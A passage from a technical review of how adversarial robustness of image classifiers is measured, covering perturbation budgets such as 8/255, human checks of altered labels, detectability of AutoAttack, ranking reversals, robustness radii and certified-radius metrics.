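Liang and colleagues also compared the perturbations on 500 images and found that the ratio ‖δ‖₁/‖δ‖₂ had a similar distribution for the Lagrangian perceptual attack and an ℓ2 attack. They suggest that this explains why the two models have similar accuracy under several attacks. This explanation fits the results for ℓ∞, ℓ2 and JPEG, but it does not explain why the perceptual model with AlexNet features has 39.0% accuracy under warps and the ℓ2-trained model only 22.8%.

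The ratio also omits much of what distinguishes perturbations. Randomly shuffling a perturbation's values could turn a smooth warp into noise without changing the ratio. A model may therefore learn quite different things from two attacks with the same distribution of ratios.

Liang and colleagues also found that the ratios changed when they used an ℓ1 distance between LPIPS features or replaced the Lagrangian attack with PWCF. They predict that a perceptually trained model would have trouble with these other patterns, but did not train or test models to check this.

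### Are unfamiliar patterns the cause?

*Implications of Solution Patterns on Adversarial Robustness*, a shorter paper by the same team (Liang, Liang and colleagues), suggests that training with PGD on one distance may not produce general robustness "at all". The poor transfer has been measured, but the role of unfamiliar patterns is still a hypothesis. Other possible causes include a conflict over which features a model should use, which Tramèr and Boneh's proof points to, and gradient masking, which explains much of the failure on MNIST.

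The sizes of the balls may also explain much of how well robustness carries over. In Laidlaw and colleagues' results, the ℓ2-trained model has 46.1% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, not far below the 55.7% of the model trained for them. The ℓ∞-trained model has only 3.7% under ℓ2 attacks, compared with 41.0% for the ℓ2-trained one. If unfamiliar patterns were the whole explanation, each model should have trouble with the other's attack. The sizes of the balls are asymmetric in the same way as the results. No perturbation in the medium ℓ∞ ball has an ℓ2 norm above 6.1, only 1.3 times the ℓ2 budget, whereas the ℓ2 ball allows changes to single values of up to 64 times the ℓ∞ budget.

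To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to vary the pattern while keeping the size fixed. On CIFAR-10, every training perturbation could have an ℓ2 norm of 0.5. One model would train on perturbations that change 30 values by about 0.09 each (a ratio of 5.5), and another on perturbations that change 3,000 values by about 0.009 each (a ratio of 55). Both training attacks would choose which values to change and in which direction. The researchers would then test each model on both patterns, using several strong attacks to rule out gradient masking.

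If unfamiliar patterns cause poor transfer, each model should do better than the other on the pattern it was trained on. If one pattern were more damaging, both models would be less accurate on it, but that alone would not reverse their order. If the same model did better on both patterns, or the two did equally well, the explanation would lose much of its support. Training a third model on a mixture of both patterns would test whether more variety in training is enough to fix the problem or whether the two kinds of robustness conflict.

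## What robust accuracy at a single budget hides

Robustness under one norm is poor evidence of robustness under another. Even under the same norm, a model's score at one budget may be a poor predictor of its score at another. The usual budgets are also less well justified than their wide use suggests.

### Where 8/255 comes from

RobustBench justifies its budgets by assuming that the true label stays the same throughout the ball. Liang and colleagues found no rigorous justification for the usual values in the literature and suspect that they are "purely empirical". They add that the same assumption could support other values. If a label survives every change of up to 8/255, it also survives every one of up to 4/255, so the assumption gives an upper limit on the budget but no reason to choose a particular value below it.

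Researchers designed or tested early defences for different ℓ∞ budgets, which Dong, Fu and colleagues list in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019). On CIFAR-10, two forms of adversarial training used 8/255 and a certified defence used 2/255. Three ImageNet defences used 16/255, four times the limit that RobustBench later adopted for that dataset.

Researchers still choose most budgets by precedent. *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, uses 8/255 on most of its datasets, as previous work did. For the greyscale images of TissueMNIST, it lowers the budget to 3/255, partly to avoid accidentally changing the true labels.

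### Do labels survive at 8/255?

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) checked this directly in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their CIFAR-10 model with 73.71% robust accuracy on RobustBench misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and the AI model GPT-4 then classified the altered images. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave its original label, or if one person gave that label with high confidence.

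By this rule, 727 images, or 7% of the test set, were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the model, so the perturbation had apparently made the image look like a different object. The others showed no clear object. If people labelled the remaining 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that models' robust accuracy would also level off near 90% as model size and training data grow.

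The panel was small, with only three raters, all from the research team, and 32 × 32 pixel images are hard to recognise even without an attack. But even if the true number of invalid images were half as large, it would still be 3.6% of the test set, six times the gap between the top two models in the ranking.

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the 727 invalid images from the test, which raises their model's score to 79.49%. But these are only images on which this model failed, so another model would have a different set removed. Some of the 727 may also have valid adversarial examples that the attack did not return. Keeping all 10,000 images and counting only the 1,902 valid failures gives an upper bound on robust accuracy of 80.98%, which a further attack on the 727 images could lower.

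*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes two more cases at 8/255, in which attacks made an ensemble classify a house as a road and a sea as a mountain. A lecture audience, choosing from a short list of classes, mostly gave the same answers as the ensemble. Two images from the defence's own developer show that such cases exist, but not how common they are.

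The problem may grow as models become more robust. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed people ImageNet pictures for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. Perturbations with an ℓ2 budget of 30 hardly affected people's answers when computed on an ordinary network, but when they were computed on an adversarially trained network, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original class. Gaziv and colleagues could also steer people towards a chosen class, which they then reported 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

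The experiment shows that a label check can miss dangerous perturbations if the researchers generate them with an ordinary network. It does not show that labels change within RobustBench's ImageNet limit, because its ℓ2 budget of 30 is about five times the largest ℓ2 norm possible within that limit.

Robust accuracy doesn't measure whether people notice a perturbation. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) showed 330 people examples of altered images, then asked them whether photographs of birds had been altered. They recognised more than 80% of the altered images at 8/255 and more than half at 4/255, but did poorly at smaller budgets. Together with the 39% that Laidlaw and colleagues found, this is evidence against calling 8/255 imperceptible on images of this size.

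Researchers can check labels for other threat models in the same way. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested an attack that lays geometric masks over images from ten ImageNet classes. Six people classified 25 images at each difficulty level, and their mean accuracy was above 93% at every level. The study is small, but it justifies the attack's settings more directly than precedent does.

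### Is AutoAttack too easy to detect?

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) object to 8/255 for a different reason. In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, they argue that AutoAttack is unrealistically strong at this budget because a simple program can detect its perturbations. Their detector uses a Fourier transform to measure how much coarse and fine detail an image contains, then passes these measurements to a standard classifier. One version examines the pixels and another the network's internal features. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results. An undetected success is an image that fools both the network and the detector.

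| Attack | Success without a detector | Undetected successes, pixel detector | Undetected successes, feature detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 100% | 0% | 0.3% |
| PGD | 99.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 42.7% | 40.7% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 53.3% | 47.0% |

The network in this test had no adversarial training, so very small perturbations can fool it. Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool look for the smallest perturbation that works. Dong and colleagues measured a median ℓ∞ distance of 0.003 for DeepFool on such a network, about a tenth of 8/255. The main attacks in AutoAttack maximise a loss and tend to use the whole budget even when a fraction of it would be enough. An attacker limited to 8/255 could use the smaller perturbations, so the results do not show that the ball contains only detectable attacks. Lorenz and colleagues also tried smaller budgets and still found AutoAttack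 less successful than the other attacks once the detector was in place. They did not test adversarially trained models, on which successful perturbations have to be larger.

The detector is part of the defence, so an evaluator has to attack it too. None of the attacks in the table was designed to avoid detection. An adaptive attack could do so by adding the detector's output to its loss and accepting a less confident misclassification. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods, and Pintor and colleagues later broke another detector with a repaired attack.

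Larger perturbations are not always easier to detect. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) tested a detector that combines two scores, using non-adaptive attacks with budgets from 0.01 to 0.1. As the budget grew, one score generally became more accurate, while the other often became less accurate.

### How rankings reverse

Suppose an evaluator knows the exact ℓ∞ radii of two models on the same five images.

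| Model | Radii | Robust accuracy at 0.01 | Robust accuracy at 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.012, 0.018, 0.024, 0.026, 0.040 | 100% | 20% |
| B | 0, 0.004, 0.034, 0.036, 0.036 | 60% | 60% |

Model A's robust accuracy is 40 points higher than the other model's at the smaller budget and 40 points lower at the larger one. Both measurements are correct, and a stronger attack would not remove the reversal.

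Dong and colleagues found such reversals in real models. They compared ordinary adversarial training with TRADES, a variant that balances accuracy on unaltered images against robustness. TRADES was less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images (84.9% against 87.3%) but more accurate under an iterative gradient attack at 8/255 (56.8% against 48.3%). It still led at a budget of 0.05 but was behind again at 0.15. The last reversal matters less, because 0.15 is about 38/255, a budget at which many altered images may no longer match their labels.

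A newer example is Redgrave and Czajka's SIP-AT, a form of adversarial training that leaves the most informative pixels of each training image unperturbed. The table compares it with ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of 200 bird species, with robustness measured by AutoAttack and results averaged over five training runs. On both datasets, another network chose the pixels to protect.

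| ℓ∞ budget | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, SIP-AT | Birds, ordinary | Birds, SIP-AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.9% | 86.1% | 34.6% | 57.2% |
| 1/255 | 80.1% | 81.3% | 27.8% | 44.0% |
| 2/255 | 76.0% | 75.7% | 22.2% | 31.7% |
| 4/255 | 66.3% | 63.0% | 13.4% | 13.7% |
| 8/255 | 45.5% | 36.5% | 4.6% | 1.6% |

SIP-AT is worse on both datasets at 8/255, by 9 points on CIFAR-10, but better on both at 1/255, by 16 points on the bird dataset. Redgrave and Czajka argue that small budgets matter more because people usually miss the perturbations, but that reason applies only where a person checks the images.

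### The case for reporting radii

Liang and colleagues recommend measuring each image's robustness radius instead of robust accuracy at a preset budget. At a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, images with radii of 0.001 and 0.030 both count as failures, although the first is far more fragile. The radii show which inputs a model handles worst. They also give robust accuracy at every budget, so the evaluator does not have to choose one in advance.

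A radius measures how far an image is from the model's decision boundary, but not how far it is from the point where the correct label changes. If people would relabel an image after a change of 0.02, a model with a radius of 0.05 on that image is too invariant. A larger radius is therefore better only up to the point where the correct label changes, and finding that point requires the same human checks as choosing a budget. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) found that ImageNet models robust at 4/255 can still have category boundaries that differ substantially from people's.

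Liang and colleagues also claim that the radius is more reliable because it doesn't depend on which of several solutions a solver finds, but neither does exact robust accuracy.

A solver only estimates the radius, and a poor search makes the estimate too large. On CIFAR-10, the median ℓ1 radius was 10.50 with FAB and 7.29 with PWCF. Both medians are below the usual budget of 12, so either solver would count at least half of the images as failures. Measuring radii accurately therefore requires a better search than measuring robust accuracy at one budget.

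Reporting radii instead of robust accuracy may not reveal that an attack is weak, because a weak attack can inflate both measures. Dong and colleagues tested a defence that adds random noise inside the network. NES, an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs, gave a median ℓ∞ distance of 0.293 and left 79.7% accuracy at a budget of 8/255. An iterative attack that averaged the true gradients over the noise reduced these figures to 0.018 and 23.5%.

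### Means, medians and curves

The statistic used to summarise a list of 10,000 radii can also change which model ranks higher. In the example above, model A has the larger mean radius (0.024 against 0.022), but model B has the larger median (0.034 against 0.024).

The area under the robustness curve equals the mean radius. Each image contributes to robust accuracy until the budget reaches its radius, so it adds an area proportional to that radius. AttackBench's score also relies on this area. An evaluator can stop the curve at the largest budget at which the labels are credible, so that a few very large radii don't dominate it. The median radius is the budget at which robust accuracy falls to about half. It doesn't reflect how fragile the weaker images are, so raising model B's two smallest radii to 0.03 would not change it.

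Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, show how badly a mean can mislead. Randomised smoothing classifies many copies of an image, each with different Gaussian noise, and returns the most common class. If a noisy copy receives that class with probability p of at least 0.5, no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 1, the radius is 1.28 for p = 0.9 and 2.33 for p = 0.99. In practice, the evaluator replaces p with a cautious estimate from a limited number of noisy copies.

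The certified radius rises steeply as p approaches 1. With 100,000 copies and σ = 1, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius from 2.3 to 3.0. For an image with p = 0, the same gain would require raising p to 0.76. A small improvement on an image that is already easy can therefore raise the average certified radius as much as a large improvement on a hard one.

Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a task whose images are split evenly between two classes. One classifier always predicts the same class, so it is wrong on half of the images. The other correctly classifies 90% of the noisy copies of every image.

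| Noisy copies per image | Average certified radius, constant classifier | Average certified radius, useful classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking of the two classifiers changes twice, although the classifiers stay the same. Beyond 200 copies, the constant classifier stays ahead because its average keeps growing with the number of copies, while the other's cannot exceed 1.28.

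The average certified radius has influenced research. Sun and colleagues reviewed ten papers from leading conferences that customised a model and claimed the best results, and seven based the claim only on this average. Sun and colleagues also tested newer training methods on CIFAR-10, which raised the average but did worse on hard images than simple training with noise. The team then set a record for the average on the same dataset by discarding hard images during training.

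The steep formula is specific to smoothing, but any mean of radii has a similar weakness. A classifier that always predicts the same class has no adversarial examples for images of that class, so its mean radius is infinite under every norm. On CIFAR-10, its median radius would be 0 and its robustness curve would be flat at 10%, both of which make it obvious that the classifier is poor.

Dong and colleagues recommend reporting the full curve of accuracy against perturbation budget as the main result. They also recommend a second curve of accuracy against the number of attack iterations or queries, which shows whether the attack needed more time.

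### Lower bounds from certificates

A certificate gives a lower bound on an image's robustness radius, which an attack cannot do. Suppose a certificate covers an image up to 0.010 and an attack finds an adversarial example at 0.020. The image is robust at a budget of 0.008 and not robust at 0.025, but the result at 0.015 is unknown. Plotting robust accuracy against budget, once from each bound, gives two curves with the true curve between them.

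Both bounds must apply to the same classifier. A smoothing certificate covers the smoothed classifier, not the network inside it, and holds only with high probability. Croce and colleagues leave certified bounds out of RobustBench because they often greatly underestimate robustness, especially for models trained without certification.

A certificate for one norm also gives a bound for others. A perturbation's ℓ2 norm is never larger than its ℓ1 or ℓ1.5 norm, so an ℓ2 certificate of 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image guarantees a radius of at least 0.5 under those norms too. The guaranteed radius falls to about 0.025 for ℓ8 and 0.009, or 2.3/255, for ℓ∞. These bounds may be loose, but they can be used to check PWCF's results for ℓ1.5 and ℓ8 without relying on any attack. An ℓ∞ certificate also covers the combined threat model of Muthukumar and colleagues at the same ℓ∞ budget, because every perturbation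 that model allows lies inside the ℓ∞ ball.

Some threat models beyond ℓp have their own certificates. For rotations and shifts, Balunović and colleagues (2019) bound the pixel values that a range of settings can produce, then verify the network for all images within those bounds. Smoothing can also add noise to a transformation's settings instead of the pixels. This is simplest when two changes in a row equal one larger change, as with adding brightness if no pixel reaches its limit. Two small rotations differ slightly from one large rotation because of interpolation, so the certificate must also allow for that error.

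For Wasserstein distance, Levine and Feizi (2019) add noise to the amounts of mass that move between neighbouring pixels. The Wasserstein limit then becomes an ℓ1 limit on these amounts. This avoids the pixel ranges that Wong and colleagues found useless. Wong and Kolter (2020) apply smoothing to the latent codes of a generative model, so the certificates cover only changes that the generator can produce.

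An LPIPS ball is harder to certify. It can contain images whose pixels differ greatly from the original's, so a small ℓ2 certificate doesn't cover it. Nor can it be described by a few parameters to which smoothing could add noise. LipSim's guarantee applies to the distance metric, not to a classifier tested with it. Evaluations under LPIPS therefore rely on attacks alone.
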